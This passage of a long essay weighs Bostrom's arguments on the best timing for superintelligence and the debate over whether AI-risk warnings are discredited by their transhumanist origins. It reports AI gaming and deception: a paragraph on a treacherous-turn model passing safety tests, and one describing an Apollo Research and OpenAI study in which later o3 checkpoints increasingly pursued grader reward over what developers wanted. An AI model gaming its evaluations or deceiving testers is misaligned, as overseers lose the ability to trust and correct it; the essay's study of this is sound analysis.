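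The third assumption matters because most people who die in a given year are old, while extinction would kill children too. Bostrom rejects the view that a life is like a cup, full at about seventy. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it does not show that a death at 85 is as bad as a death at five. If superintelligence could add centuries to both lives, the difference in age would matter much less.

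People's personal interests also depend on their age. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has a 0.05 to 0.08 per cent chance of dying within a year, so a year's delay is worthwhile for her if it lowers the risk of extinction by as little as a tenth of a percentage point. For someone in their late eighties, whose chance of dying within a year is around 10 per cent, the delay would have to lower the risk by about 10 points. A hurried launch therefore exposes the young to risk mainly for the benefit of the old. Grandparents may accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but Bostrom points out that younger people also want their parents to live, and he thinks the two effects roughly cancel out.

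### How long is it worth waiting?

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises average lifespan when

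(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below 97 per cent. This is the point at which the two averages are equal, and he does not recommend accepting such a risk.

The limit is so high almost entirely because life expectancy is assumed to rise to 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised it only from 40 years to 60, the limit would fall to 33 per cent. The limit also falls if people care less about more distant years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the 1,400 years are worth only about 33 and the 40 years about 18, so the limit is 44 per cent.

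The more realistic question is when to launch. Bostrom assumes that safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Let p₀ be the risk today, r the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ the annual death rates before and after a successful launch. The best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table shows some of his results, without discounting.

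| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits are best when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily. Waiting achieves nothing if research makes no progress, and a short wait is enough if progress is very fast.

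These waits are probably too short. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom sets the death rate before launch at a constant 2.5 per cent a year. But his figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 per cent of the world's population. Real death rates are low for most people and rise steeply in old age, so far fewer people would die in the first years of a delay than in his model. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait under his formula is 8 months with his death rate of 2.5 per cent, and about 11 years with a rate of 0.77 per cent. The present population's death rate would rise somewhat as it aged, so the right figure is probably nearer ten years.

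Bostrom also thinks a pause would do the most good once developers have a system ready to launch. Before superintelligence is possible, safety researchers can study only weaker systems. Once that system exists, they can test it and use its abilities in their own work, so he expects a burst of progress in safety, followed by diminishing returns. The resulting strategy, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to reach the capability quickly, then pause for a few months or years before using it widely.

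This strategy depends on tests revealing whether a very capable system is dangerous. In Bostrom's model of testing, a system with an 80 per cent chance of causing catastrophe fails 80 per cent of its tests. But a machine planning what he had earlier called a treacherous turn would pass nearly all of them. A late pause also requires developers to stop when they are closest to the reward. Bostrom would prefer that the leading company spend its lead on extra precautions, but he admits that such leads are now a few months.

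He lists more than a dozen dangers of an earlier pause. If governments exempt national security, research may move to the military. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may leap forward when it ends. A temporary ban may also become permanent, so nobody ever gets the benefits.

Bostrom writes that his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself support any policy, and in the forum version he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. One early reader predicted that people would still quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, headed his summary of the paper "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" (Clark 2026, *Import AI 445*).

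### Counting people who are not yet born

The calculation changes if future generations count. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with what looks like an extreme argument for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second that settlement is delayed. If computers around the stars ran human minds as software, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

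Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible should put lowering the risk of extinction ahead of speed, despite this seemingly overwhelming reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years. If their resources stay usable for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years wastes 1 per cent of them, while extinction wastes them all. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If only present people count, the same reduction is worth a delay of about 16 months.

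Many later writers use the phrase for the second kind of loss. According to *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry for effective altruists, they usually mean the loss from never settling the stars rather than from settling them late.

Delay is still risky on this view, because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. If other dangers carried a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year and superintelligence would remove them, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points, a much lower threshold than 0.77.

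A person can favor more caution without accepting Bostrom's cosmic numbers. If humanity's future matters w times as much as the lives of everyone now alive, the break-even point for a year's delay is 0.77/(1 + w) percentage points. That is about 0.4 points if the two matter equally, and less than 0.1 if the future matters nine times as much.

Bostrom noted in 2003 that people who count only present lives must weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe, and that this should lead them to emphasise speed. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out that case in detail and leaves future generations for later work. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not endorse counting only present people, all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view.

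Several readers objected that people now alive don't only want longer lives; they also want their children to have good lives and humanity to continue. One added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked human extinction for a slim chance of immortality. Another reader doubted that most people care so strongly about the distant future, since they have fewer children than before and keep burning fossil fuels. He also cited a survey in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked about it directly. But under the weighting, even a moderate concern for the future shortens the list of cases in which hurrying is best.

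Others pointed out that extinction may not be the worst outcome. A few people might control a superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If that is worse than death, it has to count for more than extinction, and a delay that made it less likely would be worth more.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. A heart patient decides for himself and risks only his own life, while those who launch a superintelligence would risk everyone's. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. Someone who favours speed could reply that people who die of old age during a delay did not consent to the delay either. The two cases are not quite equal, because most people think the duty not to impose a new danger is stronger than the duty to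 remove an old one.

### Kurzweil, Altman and the accelerationists

Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) repeats his long-standing predictions of human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity by 2045, when people will have multiplied their intelligence by merging with machines. He expects careful and well-informed people to reach "longevity escape velocity" around 2030. From then on, medicine would add at least a year to their remaining life expectancy for every year that passed. If he is right, a short delay matters much more to someone who is 80 than to someone who is 30. Kurzweil takes the dangers of AI seriously but wants safety work to continue alongside development. He declined to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, which he considered too vague to be practical.

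OpenAI's Sam Altman described a slower change in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", but he expected people to experience it as a series of wonders that soon become routine. For Vinge, the event horizon meant almost the opposite, a point people cannot see beyond. Altman proposed solving the alignment problem first, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. That order is sensible, but he gave no rule for what a company should do if it can build superintelligence before it has solved alignment.

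Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its name mocks effective altruism. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote under the name Beff Jezos. He and his allies want technology and markets to develop as fast as possible without central control. They argue from thermodynamics that the universe favours forms of life that capture and use more energy, and they have no special attachment to biological life. The investor Marc Andreessen took up similar ideas in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he described holding back AI that could have prevented deaths as "a form of murder".

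These two arguments for speed do not fit together well. Andreessen's depends on the value of people alive today, so anything that might kill them all counts heavily against it. The thermodynamic argument can hold even if humans go extinct, as long as machines carry on growing, but then its defenders cannot cite the patients whom AI would save. It also infers what people ought to want from what the universe tends to produce. Yudkowsky made a related mistake in 1998, when he assumed that whatever a superintelligence chose would be right. Someone who wants intelligence to fill the universe, but cares what kind of intelligence it is, should follow *Astronomical Waste* and put safety first.

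Matthew Barnett's *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) makes a more modest case for acceleration, based on faster medical progress, greater prosperity and a wider choice of products for the billions of people now alive. He observes that outside debates about AI, people almost never ask for a justification in terms of the next billions of years. That is a fair point about most technologies, but few of them could destroy humanity's long-term future.

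All these positions treat AI as a single thing that people must speed up or slow down. The futurist David Wood criticised More for this in Wood (2023), *The rise of AI*. He was replying to an essay in which More seemed to offer only a choice between stopping out of fear and hurrying towards the benefits. A person who wants a longer life could instead try to speed up medicine and delay superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that better treatments for ageing would make a longer wait worthwhile. If treatments slowed age-related decline by 90 per cent five years from now, people would age about as much during a 50-year wait as they now do in 5 + 45 × 0.1 = 9.5 years. He hopes that AI well short of superintelligence could help to find such treatments.

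Cryonics, which brought many of the original Extropians together, is another way to gain time. A reader on LessWrong said that Bostrom's argument for taking a gamble with a small chance of success applies equally to freezing the dead, and that nobody else dies if cryonics fails. Bostrom replied that existing methods might already be good enough but that hardly anyone uses them. Transhumanists who do sign up lose less from each year of delay, in proportion to their confidence in revival.

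### The extropians meet again

More, Yudkowsky, Sandberg and Vita-More also argued about these questions in their online debate on 9 January 2026. Vita-More (2025), *AI and Human Change*, had invited people to hear "four longtime friends with different views". According to the Human+ AI Project, which organised the event, Kurzweil opened the discussion and there was no moderator. Mindplex reports that he predicted people would come to treat AIs as conscious whether or not scientists could prove it.

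More said that everyone was already dying of ageing and that AI could help. He follows what he calls the proactionary principle, weighing what is lost by forgoing a technology as well as what is lost by using it. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), a summary of the recording, adds two of his objections. He feared that only a worldwide authoritarian regime could stop AI development, and he asked why AIs with different designs and training should all turn against people. Yudkowsky answered that, to people, a system with a thousand unfriendly objectives would look just like a system with one. This addresses the variety of goals, but not More's suggestion that AIs might settle for less than everything or make trades.

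Sandberg took a position between them. He thought nuclear weapons needed control from above, while companies and independent experts had kept computer viruses in check without it. He placed AI somewhere in between. He favoured layered safeguards, though he conceded they would eventually fail. Vita-More wanted people and AIs to adapt to each other, with people giving some weight to the preferences machines express.

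Yudkowsky told the others, "I think we have factual predictive differences here, not value differences." This is largely true of their disagreement about the danger. Max More doubts that catastrophe is likely, and he would have much less reason to hurry if he shared Yudkowsky's estimate. But Bostrom's figures show that the estimate alone does not justify a long halt. Someone who counted only the expected years of people now alive, without discounting, would launch AI even at a 95 per cent risk of catastrophe if safety research was making no progress. To prefer a halt, that person would need to be still more pessimistic, expect research to succeed, or care about something else, such as the children who would otherwise grow up and have children of their own.

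Stellar Moments reports that Yudkowsky still has some hope for a slower route to the same goals, which is to make human beings more intelligent. He argued that many people start out friendly, and that others can check whether they stay friendly as their intelligence grows. He imagined a hundred extremely cautious uploads who would alter one member of the group, study the result and then decide whether to go further. Such people might eventually solve alignment.

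Nobody has uploaded a human being, and raising intelligence through biology could take a generation or more. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, so a large share of them would die during a wait that long unless medicine or cryonics saved them. Yudkowsky accepts this because he thinks not waiting would kill everyone sooner.

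## Does the field's transhumanist origin count against its warnings?

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and many of the others who first warned about superintelligence had also hoped it would free people from ageing and death. *Views on AI aren't binary* reports that, for some researchers in AI ethics, this background undermines the moral and intellectual legitimacy of alignment research. Put as strongly as possible, the argument from origins has four steps:

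1. The warnings arose in a movement with quasi-religious hopes of immortality and a transformed universe.
2. Such a movement would predict catastrophe whether or not one was coming.
3. Nobody outside the movement has independently supported the warnings.
4. The warnings therefore deserve little trust.

The argument is that the movement's warnings are not evidence. This is a more careful claim than saying its beliefs are false because of where they came from, which would be a fallacy. Suppose someone starts with a 10 per cent probability that superintelligence would be catastrophic. If the movement had a 90 per cent chance of issuing warnings whether or not the danger was real, hearing them should leave the estimate at 10 per cent. If the chance was still 90 per cent when the danger was real but only 30 per cent when it was not, the estimate should rise to 25 per cent. So even if every premise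 is true, the argument only removes a reason to fear superintelligence and is not evidence that superintelligence would be safe.

The field's origin also matters more for some questions than for others. Whether AI is dangerous is a question of fact, so experiments and outside experts can correct a movement's mistakes about it. Which outcomes count as catastrophes depends on values, and no experiment can show that humanity ought to become posthuman. Who sets priorities depends on power. A small group's hopes can do more lasting harm to the answers to the last two questions, because evidence does less to correct them.

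### The religious reading

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has made the most detailed comparison with religion. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he found three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief in popular books on robotics and AI: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly one, and hope for a purified body to live there. He developed the parallel in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), drawing mainly on the books of Moravec and Kurzweil.

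| Ancient apocalyptic belief | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|
| Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies make minds slow, forgetful and mortal |
| God will soon establish a new kingdom | Technology will soon create a world of computation |
| The saved receive angelic bodies | People upload their minds into machines |
| The dead rise | Computers simulate the dead so exactly that they live again |
| God has fixed the course of history | Exponential progress makes the outcome inevitable |

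Geraci thinks these authors' culture supplied the pattern, though he does not claim that they set out to rewrite the Book of Revelation. He uses Japan as a contrast. In Shinto, manufactured objects can have spiritual power, as natural ones can, and in the early days of industrial robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when a factory installed them. Geraci connects this tradition with the welcome robots have had in Japanese public life.

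The comparison fits Moravec and Kurzweil well, but whether it makes transhumanism a religion depends on how religion is defined. Geraci borrows the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as negotiating what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. This is broad enough to include much moral philosophy. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan replies that atheists have long looked for meaning in improving this world, and that if working together for a better world makes a community religious, there is nothing wrong with being religious.

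In 2010 Geraci left open whether the predictions were true, but his later essay *Engineering Prophecies* argues that the parallels cast doubt on the coming of transcendent machines, since no apocalyptic vision has ever come true. That record is reasonable evidence against predictions of visible events, such as the return of Christ in a given year. It is weaker evidence against warnings of extinction, because nobody would be left to record that one had been right.

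Geraci concedes an important difference, that people can measure technological progress but not a vision in the night. But he objects that exponential growth cannot last, and in 2018 he thought Moravec's future looked little closer than it had in the 1980s, because software that suggests email replies was still far from godlike machines. Since then, machines have become capable enough to speed up AI research, but nobody has uploaded a mind. Of these two main predictions of Moravec's, the warnings depend only on the first.

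The critics' ideas also have a history. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues that attacks on the movement's millenarianism echo twentieth-century disputes about determinism and Christian postmillennialism, the belief that Christ will return after a golden age on Earth. That may be true, but it does not make the attacks wrong, just as a resemblance to the Book of Revelation does not make Moravec's ideas wrong.

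### TESCREAL and the charge of eugenics

Syed Mustafa Ali made a different criticism of Geraci's account, arguing that it missed the history and politics of race and colonialism. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, welcomed the criticism as a major contribution. Race and eugenics are central to the account by Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR.

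Torres and Gebru group seven ideologies under the name "TESCREAL bundle," an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (belief in a coming singularity), cosmism (the hope of settling and re-engineering the universe), rationalism (the movement for better reasoning that formed around Yudkowsky), effective altruism and longtermism. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explains that they coined the acronym because listing every ideology connected with each person they discussed had become unmanageable; Bostrom, for example, had ties to all seven.

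DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* argues that the values behind much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence go back to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. It also argues that racism, ableism and similar attitudes remain widespread in the movement, and that its members use the language of safety to avoid being held accountable for systems that harm marginalised people.

Torres distinguishes two waves of eugenics. In the first, eugenicists tried to change a population over many generations by influencing who had children. In the second, from the 1970s onwards, genetic engineering and other new technologies offered ways to change individuals directly. Transhumanism connects the two, because some first-wave eugenicists wanted to go beyond the human species rather than just improve it.

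Transhumanism does have a historical link to eugenics. The University of Fribourg notes that Julian Huxley promoted eugenics even after the Second World War and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Haldane had also considered eugenics as a protection against extinction. But the idea of dangerous machines has a much weaker link to eugenics. Good mentioned selective breeding only as a fallback in case computers reached a limit, and Vinge's argument that a fast-thinking machine could escape its guards does not depend on any view about human heredity.

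Modern transhumanists answer that they want individuals to choose enhancements for themselves, whereas governments in the first wave sterilised people against their will. Philosophers call this position "liberal eugenics", and Torres argues that in practice it would restrict freedom. The worry is reasonable, because if most parents selected embryos for intelligence, parents who refused might fear that their children would be left behind, and the choice would no longer feel very free. But someone can oppose all such selection and still think that a superintelligence might kill everyone.

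Torres cites, as evidence of present attitudes, leading longtermists who have approvingly cited Charles Murray, known for his claims about race and intelligence. In *Apology for an Old Email* (2023), Bostrom repudiated a message he had sent to the Extropians list in the 1990s, in which he used a racial slur and wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people. These examples show that some influential members have held such views, but not how common the views are. Someone who holds them may still judge correctly whether a machine will obey its makers. The views are a much stronger reason to keep that person from deciding whom the machine should serve than to dismiss their warnings.

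Brennan's main objection is that Torres treats people who accept one of the seven ideas as if they accepted all seven, although many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan still finds the label useful for pointing out assumptions that opponents share. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both believe that human minds are not unique and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. In the same way, Republicans and Democrats disagree about policy but both accept elections.

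Brennan is less convincing when tracing the whole critique to a rejection of technological progress. Torres has called for slowing or completely halting technological innovation, and Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies who need intensive care. This is a good objection to Torres's own programme, but it does not answer the claim about eugenics. Judging that claim by Torres's views on technology is the same mistake as judging the warnings by the hopes of the people who gave them.

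### Would the hopes have produced the warnings anyway?

Transhumanist hopes more often led to reassurance than to warnings. Moravec expected that "antisocial software would sell poorly" and that companies would soon stop making it. Kurzweil and Max More have kept their hopes for decades without concluding that AI development should stop. Yudkowsky promoted the singularity when he was most confident in it. People who hope that AI will cure ageing have a reason not to want it delayed, so their warnings about it are somewhat more credible.

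Torres's comments in the Truthdig discussion are further evidence against the second premise. Torres says that "doomers" and accelerationists have much the same vision of the future and differ mainly over how likely AI is to kill everyone. If people with the same hopes make opposite estimates of the danger, something other than their hopes must explain the difference.

Geraci's later work also separates hope from warning. In an excerpt from one of his books published by ThePrint, he writes that an apocalypse, in the proper sense, promises a better world after this one ends. He prefers to call disaster films "eschatological", because they show only the end. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is mostly eschatological in this sense, because it does not promise that anything good will follow the disaster.

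But a movement can have reasons to exaggerate danger. People who say they know how to save the world gain importance, recruits and donations. Religions often threaten damnation as well as promise salvation, and *Whose Safety?* reports Gebru and Torres's argument that the TESCREAL ideologies depend on a similar contrast between utopia and apocalypse.

James Hughes, a director of the World Transhumanist Association, had examined this problem years earlier in *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*. He wrote it for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 volume that also contains Yudkowsky's chapter on AI. Hughes found millennial thinking in secular movements, including fascism and revolutionary socialism, and argued that it can lead people to underestimate or overestimate catastrophic risks and make them fatalistic about prevention. He wanted people to learn to recognise these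 biases so that they could tell well-founded estimates of risk from biased ones.

Hughes's account suggests a more limited version of the second premise. A movement with these hopes may be too quick to expect either paradise or extinction, and may neglect futures in which AI causes serious but survivable harm. This is a good reason to be wary of near-certainty, whether Yudkowsky's about disaster or Kurzweil's about success.

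The "Maes–Garreau law", proposed by the writer Kevin Kelly, describes a form of wishful thinking that is easy to test. It holds that people tend to predict that a wonderful technology will arrive just in time for them to benefit from it. If that were true of AI, a 70-year-old would predict a much earlier date than a 30-year-old. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* found a correlation of only −0.017 between forecasters' ages and the time they expected AI to take, so age explains almost none of the variation. AI Impacts allows that another effect may be hiding the bias. It also belongs to the field whose forecasts it was checking, and it used data collected by MIRI. The test covers only predictions of when AI will arrive, not of how dangerous it will be.

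### Who else gives the warning?

The fear of powerful machines is older than organised transhumanism. Butler and Turing both expected machines to take control. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people might not be able to interfere in time once a machine was running, so they had better be quite sure its purpose was the one they really wanted. His warning is close to the modern alignment problem and came three decades before the Extropian mailing list.

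Support today is harder to assess because almost everyone in AI has now heard the arguments. In the earlier example, one informative warning raised the probability from 10 to 25 per cent. A second warning of the same strength would raise it to 50 per cent if it were fully independent, but would leave it at 25 if the second person were only repeating the first. Most real supporters are partly independent, so a second warning from one of them would raise it to somewhere between 25 and 50 per cent.

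Geoffrey Hinton spent decades developing neural networks at universities and at Google, and his scientific reputation owes nothing to transhumanism. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had once thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but changed his mind after seeing what large language models could do. One of his reasons is that many copies of a digital model can learn different things and then share them almost at once, which human brains cannot do. His fear that such machines would seek control, however, resembles arguments that Bostrom and others had already published.

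Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. In May 2023 he wrote about how "rogue AI" might arise and cited Bostrom. People of Color in Tech (2023) quotes Gebru's response that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the TESCREAL bundle. The citation shows that Bengio did not discover the danger independently, but he could still assess the argument independently, just as a mathematician can check someone else's proof. If being persuaded by Bostrom makes a scientist part of the movement, no outsider can confirm the warnings, and the third premise is true only by definition.

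Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, argues that the problem is building machines to pursue fixed objectives, because people cannot completely specify what they want. He has often quoted Wiener, so his argument has roots outside transhumanism. His institutional independence is more limited, because Open Philanthropy funded much of the launch of his Berkeley centre.

These three are not a random sample of eminent scientists. LeCun has credentials similar to Hinton's and Bengio's and dismisses the fear of extinction. Anyone who counts the converts should also count the equally eminent scientists who know the arguments and reject them. The converts' support shows that the warnings make sense to people who never shared the Extropians' hopes, but not that the warnings are right.

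Experiments depend less on anyone's reputation. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from successive stages of one training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another, and observed which it did. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward.

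This result is what one would expect if training can teach a model to pursue its score rather than what people want. The researchers had ties to the field, since Apollo grew out of the AI safety community and OpenAI's founders had read Bostrom. People's expectations influence which experiments they choose and publish, but they do not determine how a model responds, and other researchers can try similar tests on other models. They cannot easily repeat this one, because OpenAI has not released the intermediate versions of o3. The experiment also does not show whether a model that seeks reward would seize power, and safety training might reduce the effect.

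One warning comes from a very different political tradition. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

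The Chinese Communist Party does not need American donors and has little sympathy with libertarians who want to escape the state. Its warning shows that people can accept the idea without sharing the Extropians' politics. But "intelligence explosion" is Good's phrase, so the idea came to China from abroad, and the Party may have its own reasons for repeating it. Fear of AI can justify closer control of Chinese companies and a larger Chinese role in writing international rules. However, a government trying to catch up with America also has a reason to play down dangers that might slow its companies. The warning in *Qiushi* is good evidence that the concern now has support across ideologies, but much weaker evidence about how models behave.

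This combined support is enough to reject the third premise as it stands. Outsiders and experiments support parts of the warning, although few of them are fully independent. Their support is stronger for the claim that capable AI could pursue the wrong goals than for any particular probability of extinction.

### Which outcomes count as catastrophes?

The movement's origin matters more here because its hopes are built into the definition of existential risk. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) call the field's founding paradigm the "techno-utopian approach" and identify three main beliefs behind it: transhumanism, strong longtermism, and total utilitarianism, in which more well-being is always better.

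Together these beliefs explain why Bostrom counts permanent technological stagnation as an existential catastrophe, even if people live well. Cremer and Kemp suspect most people would not put a nuclear war that soon kills everyone in the same category as a billion fair and sustainable years without major technological progress.

Cremer and Kemp also give evidence that the underlying beliefs are unusual. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes total utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association received 760 responses, 90 per cent of them from men, and the respondents' median age was in the early thirties. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual view can be correct, but they object to relying on it alone when people disagree about values and the decision affects everyone.

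In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord tried to make the definition more neutral by defining an existential risk as one that threatens humanity's long-term potential. He proposed that people first reach safety and then spend a long period reflecting on what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that the reflection has to come first, because people cannot tell whether they have made humanity's potential safe until they know what it includes. Someone who values life without industry may see no catastrophe in a permanent return to simpler societies, whereas Ord counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as one.

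Ord can reply that people need not agree on an ideal future to agree that some futures are terrible. Cremer and Kemp partly accept this, since almost every moral view condemns human extinction. They propose to separate four kinds of work:

- estimating the risk of global catastrophes
- estimating the risk of human extinction
- studying why extinction would be bad, if it would
- studying which kinds of society are good or bad

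This separation would make the field's claims clearer without weakening its central warning about AI, since a machine that kills everyone causes extinction under any of these definitions. But people could no longer add a future without posthumans to the same total and present the result as a neutral estimate of danger. Journalists already misreport Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction.

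### Who sets the priorities?

Gebru recalls that many AI researchers laughed more than a decade ago when Elon Musk compared AI to summoning the devil. She says people with such fears were easy to avoid until their movement gained influence over much of the field's funding and several of its largest companies. Her complaint is more about the movement's power than about whether its warnings are true. Even if the warnings are correct, a few donors and companies should not decide alone how much attention other harms receive.

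*Views on AI aren't binary* reports AI ethics researchers' harsher explanation that rich people worry about extinction because they are unlikely to suffer from AI unless everyone else does first. This could explain why donors fund one problem rather than another, but it cannot show how likely the problem is. *Whose Safety?* gives a more specific example, arguing that AI companies' safety frameworks leave harms to Black people out of the conditions that require a company to act. No matter how common such harms became, they would not trigger the safeguards that a dangerous new capability would.

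Brennan replies that the dispute over priorities is about facts, since AI deserves attention on almost any moral view if it might wipe out humanity within 30 years. This argument holds when the probability is high. A 10 per cent chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to 820 million expected deaths, without counting anyone not yet born. At one in a million, the figure is 8,200, fewer than die each year from many ordinary causes. But if the future might contain 10¹⁶ people, a low estimate that Cremer and Kemp cite, the same chance amounts to ten billion expected lives lost. The decision therefore depends more on longtermist values when the risk is small.

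The case for longtermism also depends partly on the warnings about AI. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that many longtermists name AI as the leading existential risk of this century. If the main arguments for that risk fail, so does part of the case for putting the distant future ahead of poverty, global health and climate change. Donors to those causes therefore have good reason to want people outside the movement to examine the arguments about AI.

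The movement's hopes can also influence which remedy its members prefer. Cremer and Kemp note that Ord considers AI the largest source of existential risk in the next century, yet *The Precipice* recommends research into building aligned AI rather than delaying or stopping AI development. They suspect the reason is a belief that the technology is inevitable, or a wish to have it. On their account, the field's transhumanist origin made it too willing to take the risk it warned about. By 2025 this criticism no longer fitted Yudkowsky or the signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It still applies to companies that say superintelligence could endanger everyone but keep trying to build it. Those companies can estimate the danger better than most people, but the people who would bear the risk have not agreed to it.
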